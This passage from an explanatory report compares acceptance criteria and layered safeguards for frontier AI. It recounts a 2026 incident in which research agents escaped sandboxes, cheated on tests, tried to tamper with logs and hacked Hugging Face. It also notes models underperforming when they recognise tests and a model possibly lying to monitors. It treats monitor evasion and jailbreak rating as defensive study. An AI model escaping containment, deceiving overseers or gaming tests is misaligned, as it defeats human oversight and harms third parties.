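**Growth before the next evaluation.** A margin that is adequate today can disappear before anyone checks again. If the length of task that the agent can complete doubles every 4 months, it grows by a factor of 2^(6/4), or about 2.8, in 6 months. The agent would go from 18-hour tasks to 51-hour tasks, well past the limit. For a margin factor M and a doubling time d, the limit is reached after

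d × log₂(M).

Here that is about 4.6 months, so a six-month interval is too long. The answer is sensitive to the growth rate. Over six months, a doubling time of 3 months would give a fourfold rise, and one of 7 months a 1.8-fold rise.

This calculation suits an agent that the developer keeps updating. Without updates, a model can still improve as users find better prompts and tools, but probably more slowly. Updates also bring sudden improvements, so the developer should evaluate each major update as well as running scheduled evaluations.

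**Attacker effort.** The third margin compares the effort needed to defeat a safeguard with the effort an attacker is likely to make. Suppose half of expert testers get past a filter within 400 hours, and the developer assumes that attackers give up after 100. The median time is then four times the assumed effort. Even with this margin, if the chance of success is the same in every hour, one attacker has a 16% chance of succeeding within 100 hours. With ten separate attackers, there is an 82% chance that at least one succeeds. To cut a single attacker's chance to 5%, the developer would have to raise the median time to about 1,350 hours.

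The effort required can also fall suddenly, because others can copy an attack in minutes even if it took months to develop. Attackers may also no longer have to do the work themselves. In its technical report on its agents' attack on Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data, OpenAI advises organisations to stop assuming that the attention and coordination of individual people limit what an attacker can do. Estimating the effort in human hours may therefore overstate the safety margin.

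### Why the limit is not like a temperature

A reactor's limit on cladding temperature is based on how the hot metal reacts with steam. Engineers can heat a sample in a laboratory until it fails, and the same alloy behaves the same way in every plant. A limit set at 40-hour hacking tasks has no comparable physical basis, because an agent's danger depends on who can use it, what other tools they have and how well their targets defend themselves. If experts' estimates of the dangerous level differ by a factor of ten, a margin of 2.2 gives little assurance of safety.

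The limit can also move for reasons unrelated to the model. According to InfoCom's *Η OpenAI προτείνει όρια και δικλίδες ασφαλείας για την υπερνοημοσύνη* (2026), OpenAI's chief executive Sam Altman and president Greg Brockman want shared limits on how far AI systems may exceed human abilities. They would let these limits change as confidence in safety techniques grows and human abilities develop. It makes sense to relax a limit when defences improve, but a company under commercial pressure may become confident too soon.

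The measurements are also less reliable than a thermometer's. OpenAI proposes to base the limits partly on perplexity, a measure of how well a model predicts text. InfoCom reports that the company's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, accepts that perplexity values are hard to compare between laboratories and do not capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning. Outsiders cannot verify OpenAI's published values. A model may also perform below its real ability if it recognises a test.

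A reviewer can allow for some of this by recalculating the margin with a stricter limit. If the agent in the example became dangerous at 20-hour tasks rather than 40-hour tasks, its margin would fall from 2.2 to 1.1, and a single modest update could eliminate it.

### OpenAI's four layers

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026), published in November, describes four layers of protection. If one fails, the others should prevent harm, limit it or alert staff in time to intervene. The company's August plan named four areas, which the November account also covers:

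- **Alignment training** teaches a model to behave as its developer intends. OpenAI is training models to recognise a broken or impossible task and then stop or ask for help, and to distrust instructions from unauthorised sources.
- **Containment** limits what a model can reach. OpenAI trains its frontier models without live internet access, in restricted computing environments called sandboxes. It also has its strongest models try to break out, so that staff can find weaknesses.
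- **Monitoring** looks for dangerous behaviour while a model is working. In the system that NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents* describes, a reviewer model reads an agent's reasoning and actions, and an investigative agent then examines suspicious cases in more detail.
- **Incident response** stops the activity and limits the damage. For the most severe alerts, OpenAI expects staff to pause the activity unless they can establish within 30 minutes that the alert is false. IT之家's *OpenAI 自曝模型失控险情* reports that a central control can stop a research model's further output within 35 seconds of a command.

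The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, also lists measures that limit a model's abilities or control who has access to it. Removing a dangerous ability mainly adds capability margin, so less protection is needed from the other layers.

OpenAI relies on different layers at different stages. During training, when it is less certain of a model's alignment, it depends more on containment and monitoring. Once employees or customers use the model, alignment and system-level controls become more important, because the model needs wider access to be useful. A company's policy can list four layers when only one or two are working in a particular test, so a reviewer should ask which layers are working at each stage.

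### Hugging Face: four layers in principle

This was the situation at OpenAI in July 2026, when the company was testing how well several models could hack. Agents that were supposed to be isolated reached the internet, communicated with one another and broke into parts of Hugging Face's systems between 11 and 13 July. They were trying to cheat on the test. The main model involved was a research prototype that OpenAI did not intend to release.

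OpenAI invited outside investigators to study the agents' behaviour. Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026), in *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, describe six days of work for METR, a non-profit that tests AI systems, at OpenAI's offices. According to the account published by Redwood Research, a safety research organisation, about 1,200 agents were involved. They sent more than 70,000 messages and files, and about 700 of the agents attacked Hugging Face.

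According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) and the technical report, the four kinds of protection were in very different states:

| Protection | State during the July tests |
|---|---|
| Alignment training | Earlier training had reinforced some forms of cheating. Some agents refused to join the attack, but many did not |
| Containment | In place, but agents found previously unknown flaws in the supporting software |
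| Monitoring | The monitors that read agents' reasoning were not running on these tests, although general security monitoring was |
| Incident response | Staff investigated early alerts but allowed testing to continue or resume |

OpenAI had left out many of the safeguards it uses in its products to measure what the models could do without them. This is a reasonable way to measure capability, but it meant that safety depended almost entirely on containment. OpenAI later found that its usual product instructions and software can make models over 100 times less likely to compromise infrastructure in the same kind of test. The company designed that test itself after the incident, so the result may not hold for a different kind of misbehaviour.

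OpenAI staff had time to intervene. An internal team noticed unauthorised messages and internet access in late May. On 27 June, staff traced a security tool's alert to a hacking test, but on-call staff advised that stopping the test was unnecessary. On 5 July, after an outage, staff found that agents had taken control of an internal service. They fixed the weaknesses they knew about and resumed testing on 7 July, but agents regained internet access the next day. Sabin (2026), in *OpenAI had warnings before its agents broke out*, reports that OpenAI missed several warning signs or failed to act on them.

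The June alert came two weeks before the first breach of Hugging Face, so faster detection alone would not have prevented the attack. Someone with the authority to stop the test also had to recognise that the alert was serious. OpenAI accepts that some early signals should have triggered an earlier response. On 20 July, four days after Hugging Face disclosed the attack, the company linked it to its own agents.

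Containment failed again on 20 September, when a network misconfiguration let a model in training reach the internet, but this time another layer worked. According to Business Today's *OpenAI strengthens AI safety checks after models attempt unexpected actions during training*, the monitoring system flagged the breach within 15 minutes, and a person began reviewing it three minutes later. IT之家 reports that OpenAI then stopped training and evaluating its most capable models for 11 days.

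OpenAI concludes from the July incident that it should never assume any single control is fully robust, and that each security objective needs several overlapping, independent controls. Making the controls independent is the hardest part.

### How one model can weaken several layers

The barriers in a reactor can share a cause of failure, such as a flood. The layers of defence around an AI model all apply to the same model, so a change in its behaviour can affect every one of them.

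A more capable model is better at finding flaws in its containment. It may also be harder to monitor, as InfoCom reports OpenAI has found. Similarly, training that accidentally rewards cheating can both make the model less aligned and give it practice at probing its surroundings. OpenAI found that cheating and unauthorised communication increased during training that contributed to the main model in the July incident.

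Some layers also depend directly on others. If a monitor misses a dangerous action, the response team receives no alert. Unless staff have another way to discover the problem, monitoring and response are closer to two steps in one safeguard than to two independent chances to stop the action.

Monitors built from similar models may share the same weaknesses. METR's investigators could not read all the records by hand, so they used AI models to help. The Indian Express' *After OpenAI’s bots went rogue, watchdogs were kept on a short leash* reports that the agents' reasoning often swayed these models, which Hjalmar Wijk of METR called "very credulous". One of the models was GPT-5.6 Sol, which had itself taken part in the attack. Mother Jones' *We're now relying on AI to police AI* (2026) reports that the investigators did not notice it lying in its analysis, but were not confident that they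 would have detected any lies.

Attempts to strengthen one layer can also weaken another. If training penalises a model for mentioning cheating in its written reasoning, the model may learn to cheat without mentioning it. The model would then look better aligned, but a monitor that relies on its reasoning would miss more of the cheating. For this reason, OpenAI recommends hiding a model's step-by-step reasoning from automated graders, according to The Indian Express' *How OpenAI plans to make training AI models safer*.

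A more promising approach is to build some layers without AI. Bloomfield and Rushby (2024), in *Assurance of AI Systems From a Dependability Perspective*, recommend surrounding AI components with simpler guards, ending in conventionally engineered ones that assessors can understand thoroughly. A disconnected network cable, for instance, blocks traffic however persuasive the model is. But a conventional guard cannot judge whether a long scientific answer would help someone build a weapon, because that requires understanding language. A developer may therefore need AI for the guard as well.

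Touzet and colleagues found that all five industries they studied combine firm guarantees against certain events with estimates of the remaining risk. They think opaque AI models make such guarantees difficult, and they want research into AI that developers can prove safe. Bloomfield and Rushby regard existing proposals for guaranteed safe AI as speculative, so conventional guards seem the better choice for now.

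### The beta-factor model

Reactor engineers often estimate the effect of shared causes with the beta-factor model. In this model, a fraction β (beta) of each layer's failures comes from causes that defeat every layer at once, and the rest happen independently.

If each of n layers misses a dangerous attempt with probability q, the probability that all of them miss it is approximately

βq + ((1 − β)q)ⁿ.

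For three layers that each miss 10% of attempts:

1. If all failures are independent, β is zero. The three layers miss 0.1 × 0.1 × 0.1 of attempts, or 0.1%.
2. If a tenth of each layer's failures have a shared cause, that cause alone defeats all three layers in 0.1 × 0.1, or 1%, of attempts.
3. Each layer also misses 9% of attempts for independent reasons. These misses coincide in all three layers in 0.09 × 0.09 × 0.09, or about 0.07%, of attempts.
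4. The total is about 1.1%, eleven times the figure for independent layers.

Almost all of the remaining risk comes from the shared cause. Adding a fourth layer with the same weakness would cut the total only from 1.07% to 1.01%, whereas halving β would cut it to 0.59%. A developer with several layers should therefore usually look for weaknesses the layers share before adding another.

The model simplifies by assuming that a shared cause defeats every layer, although some causes defeat only two out of three. It also treats β as a fixed property of the equipment. Reactor engineers can estimate β from records of similar components failing together. But an attacker who discovers a shared weakness will use it repeatedly, so a β measured before the discovery would be much too low.

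### One release judged against a risk limit

In another invented example, a developer wants to let an agent manage software for electricity companies. Analysts expect that once every 100 years, the agent or an outsider who has manipulated it will make a serious attempt to cause a deadly blackout. Three layers protect against this: a sandbox, an automatic monitor that blocks dangerous commands, and staff who must approve every high-risk command. Each misses 10% of attempts. The regulator allows a risk of at most 1 in 10,000 per year.

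| Share of failures with a common cause (β) | Attempts that all three layers miss | Risk per year | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0% | 0.1% | 1 in 100,000 | Passes |
| 1% | 0.2% | about 1 in 51,000 | Passes |
| 10% | 1.1% | about 1 in 9,300 | Fails |
| 30% | 3.0% | about 1 in 3,300 | Fails |
| 100% | 10% | 1 in 1,000 | Fails |

The release passes by a factor of ten if the layers are independent, but narrowly fails if β is 10%. The cutoff is a little over 9%, so a developer who wants approval has a reason to prefer an estimate of 9% to one of 10%. There appear to be no published estimates of β for AI safeguards, let alone any precise enough to distinguish the two.

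Whether the release meets the limit depends just as much on the number of attempts. At one attempt every ten years, it would only just meet the limit even with fully independent layers. The estimate of one per century assumes that the agent is very well aligned. In July, hundreds of OpenAI's agents took part in an attack within a week, so a flaw in training can produce many attempts at once. The same flaw might weaken the other layers, and the beta-factor model does not include that connection.

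### The same release with margin and layer conditions

A regulator could add further conditions. The electricity agent is the one that could complete 18-hour hacking tasks. Its developer plans to keep updating it and to evaluate it again in six months. The monitor uses the same underlying model as the agent.

| Condition | Finding | Verdict |
|---|---|---|
| The agent stays below the dangerous level until the next evaluation | It is expected to reach 51-hour tasks, against a limit of 40 | Fails |
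| An attacker with 100 hours has at most a 5% chance of defeating the monitor | The chance is 16% | Fails |
| No known single cause can defeat two layers | Agent and monitor share a model, so a message that misleads one may mislead the other. Staff also see only the monitor's summary | Fails |
| Every layer stops at least 80% of attempts when the others are switched off | Each stops 90% | Passes |
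| Staff can stop the agent before it does serious harm | They need about an hour, and the fastest known attack takes about a day | Passes |

The developer can respond to each failure. If it evaluates the agent every three months, the expected ability at the next evaluation falls to 30-hour tasks, which is below the limit. The developer can also strengthen the monitor and switch it to a model from a different supplier. It can show staff the original commands instead of the monitor's summary, and add a conventional control that physically prevents the agent from switching off certain equipment.

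These changes should also reduce β. If it falls to 5%, the estimated risk is about 1 in 17,000 per year, and the release meets the numerical limit as well. The conditions are useful because they identify what the developer needs to fix, which a risk estimate of 1 in 9,300 does not. They also allow the regulator to refuse the release without first settling whether β is 9% or 10%.

The conditions contain arbitrary numbers of their own, including the 40-hour limit and the 5% chance, and a regulator could set these so loosely that almost anything would pass. A release could also meet all five conditions and still be too dangerous if serious attempts are much more common than analysts expect. The conditions therefore cannot replace the risk estimate, even if the estimate is rough.

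### The data these tests need

To measure the joint failure rate, the developer has to switch on all three layers together and count the attempts that get past every one. By the zero-failure bound, about 3,000 independent trials without a joint failure would support a rate of at most 0.1%. If the true rate were 1.1%, the same test would produce about 32 joint failures, so it would easily distinguish the two estimates.

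Showing that the electricity agent meets its limit takes far less testing. At one attempt per century, the layers together can miss 1% of attempts and still meet the limit, which about 300 trials without a miss would support. Making the trials independent and realistic is harder. The 1,200 agents in the July incident were in separate sandboxes but shared what they discovered, so they would not count as 1,200 independent trials. Greenblatt (2026) reports in a short summary of the METR investigation that the agents found a universal way to cheat on the test within four hours.

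Companies can estimate β from records of near misses, which are dangerous attempts that some layers missed but that did no serious harm. Suppose a company has records of 200 serious attempts, and the sandbox and the monitor each missed 20. If their misses were independent, both would be expected to miss about 2 of the same attempts. If they both missed 6, β is about 24%. But with so few cases, the 95% interval runs from about 1% to more than 60%, so companies would probably have to pool their records.

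The Decoder's *After Hugging Face incident, METR urges independent root-cause investigations* reports that METR documented 44 incidents at Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI in which agents deliberately acted against their users' intentions. METR wants companies to log such incidents systematically and have independent researchers lead or review investigations of the worst ones. Calculating a failure rate from these 44 incidents would also require the number of attempts that the safeguards stopped.

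Records also leave out anything that every layer missed. Random checks can help estimate how much was missed. NDTV Profit reports that OpenAI re-examines 5% of the activity that passes its first automated screen. If the checks found 3 dangerous cases, the company could estimate that the screen had missed about 60 in all. Frontier training runs skip this screen and go straight to the reviewer model, so the sample gives no information about what the reviewer misses there. The records must also be trustworthy, since the agents in July tried to tamper with logs. OpenAI says the attempts it observed did not affect the logs its monitors use.

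A developer can measure part of the elicitation gap, the difference between a model's tested performance and its best performance, by giving an outside team more time, better tools and permission to train the model further. It should record how performance rises with effort. If scores are still rising when the testers stop, the developer has not found the model's best performance and should allow a larger margin. After release, it can compare the test results with what users achieve.

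The developer should compare its response time, meaning how long it takes to detect, understand and stop an attack, with how long the attack takes to do serious harm. When OpenAI replayed the July incident with its new monitoring, the system alerted staff about 30 minutes after the agents escaped and more than 30 hours before the agents breached Hugging Face, according to Business Today. If staff then took the full 30 minutes they are allowed before pausing the activity, they would have stopped it more than a day before the breach.

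A replay is an easier test than a new attack, because the company already knew what to look for. A faster attack would leave much less time to detect it. OpenAI is moving towards checks at least every 30 minutes during frontier training runs. If it checked exactly every 30 minutes, a five-minute attack would fall between two checks five times out of six. Periodic monitoring therefore needs support from controls that block the most dangerous actions before they happen.

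### Pairing a numerical limit with ALARP

Another way to combine criteria is to split the safety case for a machine-learning component into two claims. The first is that the component meets a numerical limit, with a stated level of statistical confidence. The second is that its developer has made the remaining risk as low as reasonably practicable (ALARP).

A warehouse robot might have to recognise when a person waves it through. The dangerous error is to detect a signal that nobody gave. The numerical claim might be that the robot makes this error in no more than one case in 10,000. The ALARP (as low as reasonably practicable) claim is that the developer kept improving the training data, the model and the other safeguards for as long as the benefit justified the cost.

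The two claims need different evidence. Choices made while building the model support the ALARP claim, but showing that the model meets the limit takes a final test on representative data that the developer has not used to build or tune it. Both claims also depend on a good specification at the start and on monitoring in service, where conditions may differ from those in the test.

Each criterion covers a weakness in the other. If the best available sign-recognition software missed one stop sign in 200, it could satisfy the ALARP claim, but the numerical limit would bar it from driving a car on its own. Once a developer has met the limit, only the ALARP claim gives it a reason to adopt a cheap improvement. This matters in AI because methods change quickly, and a fixed list of required safeguards would soon be out of date.

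For the electricity agent, the numerical claim would still depend on the uncertain value of β. Under the ALARP claim, the developer would have to use a different model for the monitor unless the cost was grossly disproportionate to the benefit, even if the release already met the limit. Without data on joint failures, the developer would struggle to show how much the change helps, and could underestimate the benefit and decline a safeguard it ought to adopt.

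## Acceptance criteria that AI developers and governments now use

None of the main rules for frontier AI contains a numerical limit like the one for the electricity agent. Developers work from policies they wrote themselves, and recent laws mostly require them to publish and follow such a policy. METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025) counts twelve companies with a published policy. Every policy in METR's original 2024 review used capability thresholds.

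These documents can be compared on six points: whether there is a risk metric, a limit on that metric, a required safety margin, and a test of the protective layers; who decides; and what happens if a model fails.

### The EU Code of Practice

The EU's AI Act places duties on companies whose general-purpose models pose "systemic risk". A company can demonstrate compliance by signing the Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, published in July 2025. Its safety and security chapter comes closer to a full acceptance criterion than any other current document.

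For each risk, the developer defines risk tiers. The tiers must be measurable and based on what the model can do, though the developer may also include the model's tendencies or an estimate of risk. At least one tier must be above the model's current level. Tiers are required for four risks: weapons of mass destruction, cyberattack, loss of control and harmful manipulation. For other risks, the developer may use another type of criterion if tiers are unsuitable. The developer must then justify why its criteria keep each risk, and the overall risk, acceptable.

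The developer must also apply a safety margin that allows for the model improving after the assessment, the tests missing some of its ability, and attackers getting around the safeguards. These are close to the three margins that a developer could measure for the electricity agent. However, the Code requires only an "appropriate" margin, so a company that stops 10% short of a dangerous tier and one that stops at a third of it could both claim to comply.

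If a risk is unacceptable, or soon will be, the developer may not proceed until it has dealt with it, which can mean restricting or withdrawing the model. The developer must also send the EU's AI Office what is in effect a safety case, a report that justifies its decision and lists the conditions under which the justification would no longer hold. Since August 2026 the European Commission has been able to fine developers that breach the EU AI Act up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher.

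The main gap is that the developer chooses the tiers and decides what "acceptable" means. METR's *Example Safety and Security Framework (Draft)* (2025), based mainly on the Code, contains suggested wording and placeholder sections for a company to fill in. The AI Office can challenge a company's choices, but the Code sets no probability of harm to compare them with.

### A definition of catastrophe without a probability

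California's SB 53, in force since January 2026, requires large developers to publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk. The law defines catastrophic risk as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The harm must result from one of several causes, such as the model giving expert-level help with a biological weapon. Anthropic's draft bill of October 2026 uses the same figures.

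Both texts define how severe an incident must be to count as a catastrophe, but neither sets an acceptable probability for one. Suppose one developer accepts a 1 in 100 chance per year of such an incident, and another accepts only 1 in 10 million. Both could publish a framework that complies with the law, although the first accepts 100,000 times the risk.

Stelling, Murray and colleagues (2025) note in *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* that a developer can be fined up to $1 million for each violation of its own framework, but that it is unclear what counts as a violation. Only companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must publish a framework, so a single fine is less than 0.2% of their annual revenue. Penalizing companies for breaking their own promises also gives them a reason to promise little.

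The lawsuit California filed against OpenAI in November 2026 may be a greater threat. According to ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms*, the state's attorney general described the Hugging Face attack as one of 80 incidents that showed a "loss of control".

### OpenAI's Preparedness Framework

OpenAI has two frameworks. The *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, explains how the company complies with California's law and the EU Code. The older Preparedness Framework contains the company's own rules. Its second version, from April 2025, still appears to be in force in December 2026, although Constantin (2026) reported in August that OpenAI was rewriting it (*OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach*).

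OpenAI's *Our updated Preparedness Framework* (2025) describes two capability thresholds, which apply to biological and chemical weapons, cyberattacks and AI self-improvement:

- A model with **High** capability could amplify existing routes to severe harm. It needs adequate safeguards before release.
- A model with **Critical** capability could open up new routes that have no precedent. It also needs adequate safeguards during development.

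OpenAI first placed a model at the Critical level in September 2026. *Path to Astra* explains that OpenAI judged that Astra, with the right tools and access, could find unknown security flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step.

At both levels, OpenAI's framework requires safeguards that "sufficiently minimize" the risk of severe harm, which it defines as death or grave injury to thousands of people, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. An incident that killed 500 people would therefore count as a catastrophe under California's law but not as severe harm under OpenAI's framework.

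OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group, made up of internal safety leaders, reads one report on the model's capabilities and another on its safeguards. It then assesses the residual risk, a step that many capability-threshold policies lack, and makes a recommendation. OpenAI's leadership makes the decision. But OpenAI does not define "sufficiently", so an outsider cannot tell whether the leadership applied a strict or a lenient standard.

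### OpenAI's safety cases for training

The agents that attacked Hugging Face were taking part in an internal test, so a check before release would have come too late. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, published in September 2026, argues that developers should have to produce structured safety documents before continuing any frontier training run that uses reinforcement learning, a method in which a model learns from rewards. It describes full safety cases as an aspiration, and OpenAI is still writing the framework for them.

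According to 卜, in *OpenAI发布AI训练安全准则*, an article on the Chinese business site Wallstreetcn, the process works as follows:

1. The training team writes a safety case that covers alignment training, containment and monitoring.
2. Someone else writes a dissent report, which looks for holes in the argument and gives an independent assessment of the risk. The training team has to respond.
3. Senior leaders review the case. They include the head or a vice-president of research, the head of safety and the chief scientist, and any one of them can veto the run.
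4. If nobody acknowledges a priority safety alert within a set time, training pauses automatically. Staff must also have a plan for pausing every affected run if a new problem, such as a security flaw, could invalidate the safety case.

The dissent report resembles the written doubts that Bloomfield and Rushby want reviewers to attach to an argument. The vetoes also make approval harder. If three reviewers judged independently and each had an even chance of stopping a dangerous run, one dangerous run in eight would still get through. The real share is probably higher, because the reviewers read the same documents and work for a company that wants the run to succeed. OpenAI tries to counter this by making safety part of the performance reviews of senior leaders responsible for a run.

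The automatic pause is the firmest rule because it does not depend on anyone's estimate of the risk, but it covers only alerts that nobody acknowledges. In June 2026, OpenAI's staff responded to an alert about the hacking tests and advised that stopping was unnecessary, so this rule alone would not have prevented the attack on Hugging Face.

By November, OpenAI required a safety review before a model could move from research to use by employees, and another before it reached customers. The company has also held back a model, GPT-6.1 Astra, to allow more time to meet its safety standards, but it has not published the level of risk at which it would delay a release.

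### Anthropic and Google DeepMind

The third version of Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy, in force since February 2026, relies heavily on Risk Reports, in which the company describes its models' abilities, the main threats and its safeguards, and judges the overall risk. Earlier versions committed Anthropic to pausing if its safeguards were not ready. Under version 3, a delay depends largely on whether the company believes it leads the field and the risk of catastrophe is significant.

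The reports rate risk in words. For example, a report on possible sabotage by Claude Opus 4.6 rated the risk as very low but not negligible. This is more informative than stating that a model has crossed a threshold, because it takes the safeguards into account. But readers cannot compare the rating with a numerical limit, since one reader might take "very low" to mean 1 in 1,000 per year and another 1 in a million per year.

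Google DeepMind bases its Frontier Safety Framework on Critical Capability Levels, the levels at which a model could cause severe harm without extra protection. Its tests include alert thresholds meant to warn the company before a model reaches one of these levels. The thresholds provide a capability margin, but the framework does not specify how large that margin must be. Under the third version, from September 2025, the company reviews a safety case before the external launch of a model that has reached a critical level, and before some large internal deployments.

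*All the lab's AI safety plans* (2025) compares Google DeepMind's and Anthropic's 2025 policies on who makes these decisions. It reports that bodies such as the AGI Safety Council approve Google DeepMind's response to an alert, while Anthropic refers high-risk cases to its board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, which helps choose the board.

| Document | Risk metric | Limit | Safety margin | Test of layers | Who decides | If the test fails |
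|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| EU Code of Practice | Capability tiers; risk estimates optional | Developer chooses it | Required, but no fixed size | Safeguards must withstand attack; no test of independence | Developer, supervised by the AI Office | No release until fixed; possible fine under the AI Act |
| California's SB 53 | Deaths, injuries and property damage | None on probability | None | None | Developer | Fine for violating its own framework |
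| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Capability levels | Risk "sufficiently" minimised | No fixed size | Review of safeguards, guided by defence in depth | OpenAI's leadership | No release; at Critical, safeguards also needed during development |
| OpenAI's training practices | None published | None on overall risk | No fixed size | Case must cover three layers | Senior leaders, each with a veto | Training stops |
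| Anthropic's policy, version 3 | Capability thresholds and verbal risk ratings | No numerical limit | No fixed size | Reports assess safeguards; no fixed test | Company leadership, with board oversight | Delay depends partly on competitors |
| Google DeepMind's framework | Critical Capability Levels | Safety case judged adequate | Early alerts, but no fixed size | Review of safeguards; no test of independence | Internal governance bodies | No external launch until approved |

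### Marginal risk as a criterion

Most of these policies count only some of the harm that a model could contribute to. OpenAI and California both use versions of marginal risk. OpenAI tracks a capability only if, among other conditions, the risk is "net new", meaning that people could not cause the same harm using existing tools without frontier AI. California's law excludes information that is publicly available in much the same form from a source other than an AI model of this kind.

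Developers have sensible reasons for using it. Withholding a model because it can repeat what is in a chemistry textbook would do little for safety. A comparison with existing tools is also easier to measure than the total risk of an attack, as in the biology trial with novices. Anthropic also argues in version 3 of its policy that if a careful developer paused while others continued, the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace, and the careful one would lose its ability to do safety research at the frontier.

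This argument can be right for one developer and still lead to a bad result when all of them use it. Suppose the chance of a mass-casualty biological attack is 1 in 1,000 per year without AI. Four developers have equally capable models, any one of which would double that chance if released. An attacker needs only one, so the other three add no further risk. If each developer assumes that its rivals will release their models anyway, all four correctly report a marginal risk of zero, even though together they have raised the annual risk to 2 in 1,000.

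The reactor rule deals with this by allowing a small increase in core damage frequency only while the plant's total stays below a limit. If a similar rule capped the total risk of a biological attack at 1.5 in 1,000 per year, the developers could not release any of the four models, regardless of what each expected its rivals to do.

The AI version would be harder to enforce. A reactor operator controls its whole plant and can reduce the total by improving another part, but an AI developer cannot make its rivals improve their safeguards. Refusing permission to only one of the four would achieve nothing, so a government would have to apply the cap to all of them at once. Even then, a developer in another country could undermine it.

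OpenAI's framework gives the tools available in 2021 as a baseline, so that each new model doesn't make the next one look safer by comparison. The framework also allows OpenAI to adjust its requirements if a rival releases a high-risk system without comparable safeguards. OpenAI must first confirm that the risk has changed, announce the adjustment, establish that it does not "meaningfully" increase the overall risk of severe harm, and keep its own safeguards more protective than the rival's. These conditions are stricter than simply matching the rival's safeguards, but they don't set a limit on total risk.

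The Frontier Model Forum's *FMF Technical Report on Frontier Risk Taxonomy and Thresholds* (2025) treats the choice of baseline as an open question that might benefit from a shared industry approach. It also says that deciding on acceptable trade-offs between risk and benefit requires public discussion. Until then, a developer that uses marginal risk should at least report the result against both a fixed baseline and its competitors.

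### The draft jailbreak rating

The Frontier Model Forum's draft Jailbreak Rating Framework of November 2026 applies marginal risk to a narrower problem. A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. The draft rates jailbreaks that help with cyberattacks, so that different companies can describe their severity in the same terms. Tom's Hardware's *New framework grades AI jailbreaks* describes four scores, each from 0 to 3:

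| Component | Score of 0 | Score of 3 |
|---|---|---|
| Capability gain | Attacker gains nothing beyond existing models and tools | Model performs about as well as one without safeguards |
| Capability scope | Works for one specific action or target | Works across at least two unrelated types of cyberattack |
| Ease of deployment | Needs continual guidance from an expert | A novice can use it to automate an attack |
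| Ease of discovery | Needs great expense, special access or specialised equipment | Anyone can look it up |

The first two scores measure severity and the others measure likelihood. The framework adds the scores to reach a final rating from low to critical, but capability gain sets a minimum and a maximum for the result.

The ceiling prevents a jailbreak that gives attackers no new ability from outranking one that does, which could happen if the scores were simply added. For example, a hypothetical jailbreak that is easy to find, easy to use and works for many kinds of attack, but offers nothing attackers could not already get elsewhere, would score 0 for gain and 3 for each of the other factors, a total of 9. A second jailbreak that scores 3 for gain and 1 for each of the other factors would total only 6, even though it gives attackers a new ability. The floor keeps a powerful jailbreak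 from getting a very low rating merely because it is hard to find, which is sensible because someone could publish it the next day.

The rating combines a single total with one component that the others cannot outweigh. Regulators could design other criteria the same way, for example so that a good average cannot make up for a missing layer of protection.

Its weakness is a moving baseline. Suppose a jailbreak in 2026 makes a model write attacks that no other available tool can produce. If another model offers the same help freely in 2028, an identical jailbreak would score 0 for gain, although the attacks would be just as harmful. Developers are still supposed to deal with jailbreaks that score 0 through their ordinary policies. Anthropic had published an early draft of a similar system in July, and Tom's Hardware reports that it also used a moving baseline.

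The rating helps a security team decide which flaw to fix first. It does not specify which flaws should block a release, so a company would have to add a rule such as "no release with an unresolved critical jailbreak". The Forum is taking comments until 21 December 2026 and advises against relying on the draft in the meantime.

### What reviews of the frameworks found

Stelling and colleagues at the research group SaferAI scored twelve developers' frameworks in 2025 on 65 criteria taken from risk management in AI and other industries. Scores ranged from 8% for Cohere to 34% for Anthropic, with a median of 18%. A company that adopted all the best practices found across the twelve frameworks would have scored 54%, so developers could make up much of the shortfall without new science.

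Every company scored below 25% on defining how much risk it would tolerate. Many thresholds used words such as "severe" or "acceptable" without a measurable condition. Most companies also scored close to zero on looking for unidentified risks, which is another form of the problem of completeness uncertainty.

The review also found weak decision-making arrangements. Companies often wrote that they "may consider" serious steps such as pausing development, and it was unclear who had the final say or a veto. Seven of the twelve companies scored zero on involving internal auditors. Some commitments had weakened over time without a clear explanation. Several companies measured risk relative to competitors, which Stelling and colleagues warn could let standards decline across the industry.

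The scores measure what companies wrote down, and a company may do more or less in practice. The criteria follow a framework whose lead author, Siméon Campos, also worked on the review, so they partly reflect one group's idea of good risk management. The review came before version 3 of Anthropic's policy and OpenAI's safety cases for training. OpenAI's vetoes now establish who can stop a training run, but neither change provides a numerical risk tolerance.

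The 2026 review by Ziosi and colleagues still lists the link between acceptance criteria and actual harm as an open problem.

### The York critique of frontier safety cases

A company could fill these gaps and still write a poor safety case. Feakins and colleagues, two of whom work in safety engineering at the University of York, argue that AI researchers have adopted the term "safety case" but left out much of the method. Researchers justify safety cases for AI by pointing to their use in other industries, but Feakins and colleagues say this justification holds only if AI researchers also use those industries' methods.

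In those industries, a safety case starts with the design and continues until the system goes out of service. For AI, it might cover whether to change the training data so that a model learns less about biological weapons, or whether to build a new type of model whose reasoning would be harder to read. Feakins and colleagues find little discussion of these decisions in the AI literature.

They also object to splitting a safety case into separate cases, such as one for the first stage of training, because decisions at one stage affect the risks at another. They argue that a more capable model needs a more careful organisation around it, whereas one influential paper implies that arguments about a company's culture matter only for weak models.

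OpenAI's practices for training partly address this criticism because they require an argument long before release. But the case concerns a training run, so someone still has to make sure that its assumptions hold when employees and customers start using the model.

Ryan Greenblatt, one of the outside investigators of the Hugging Face attack, makes a different criticism. He thinks that writing safety cases harms people's reasoning, and that developers should concentrate on collecting evidence. Feakins and colleagues accept the danger of "paper safety", in which a document merely confirms a decision already made. They reply that a proper safety case gathers evidence about risk throughout development. The Nimrod case shows that this does not happen automatically, even in an industry with long experience.

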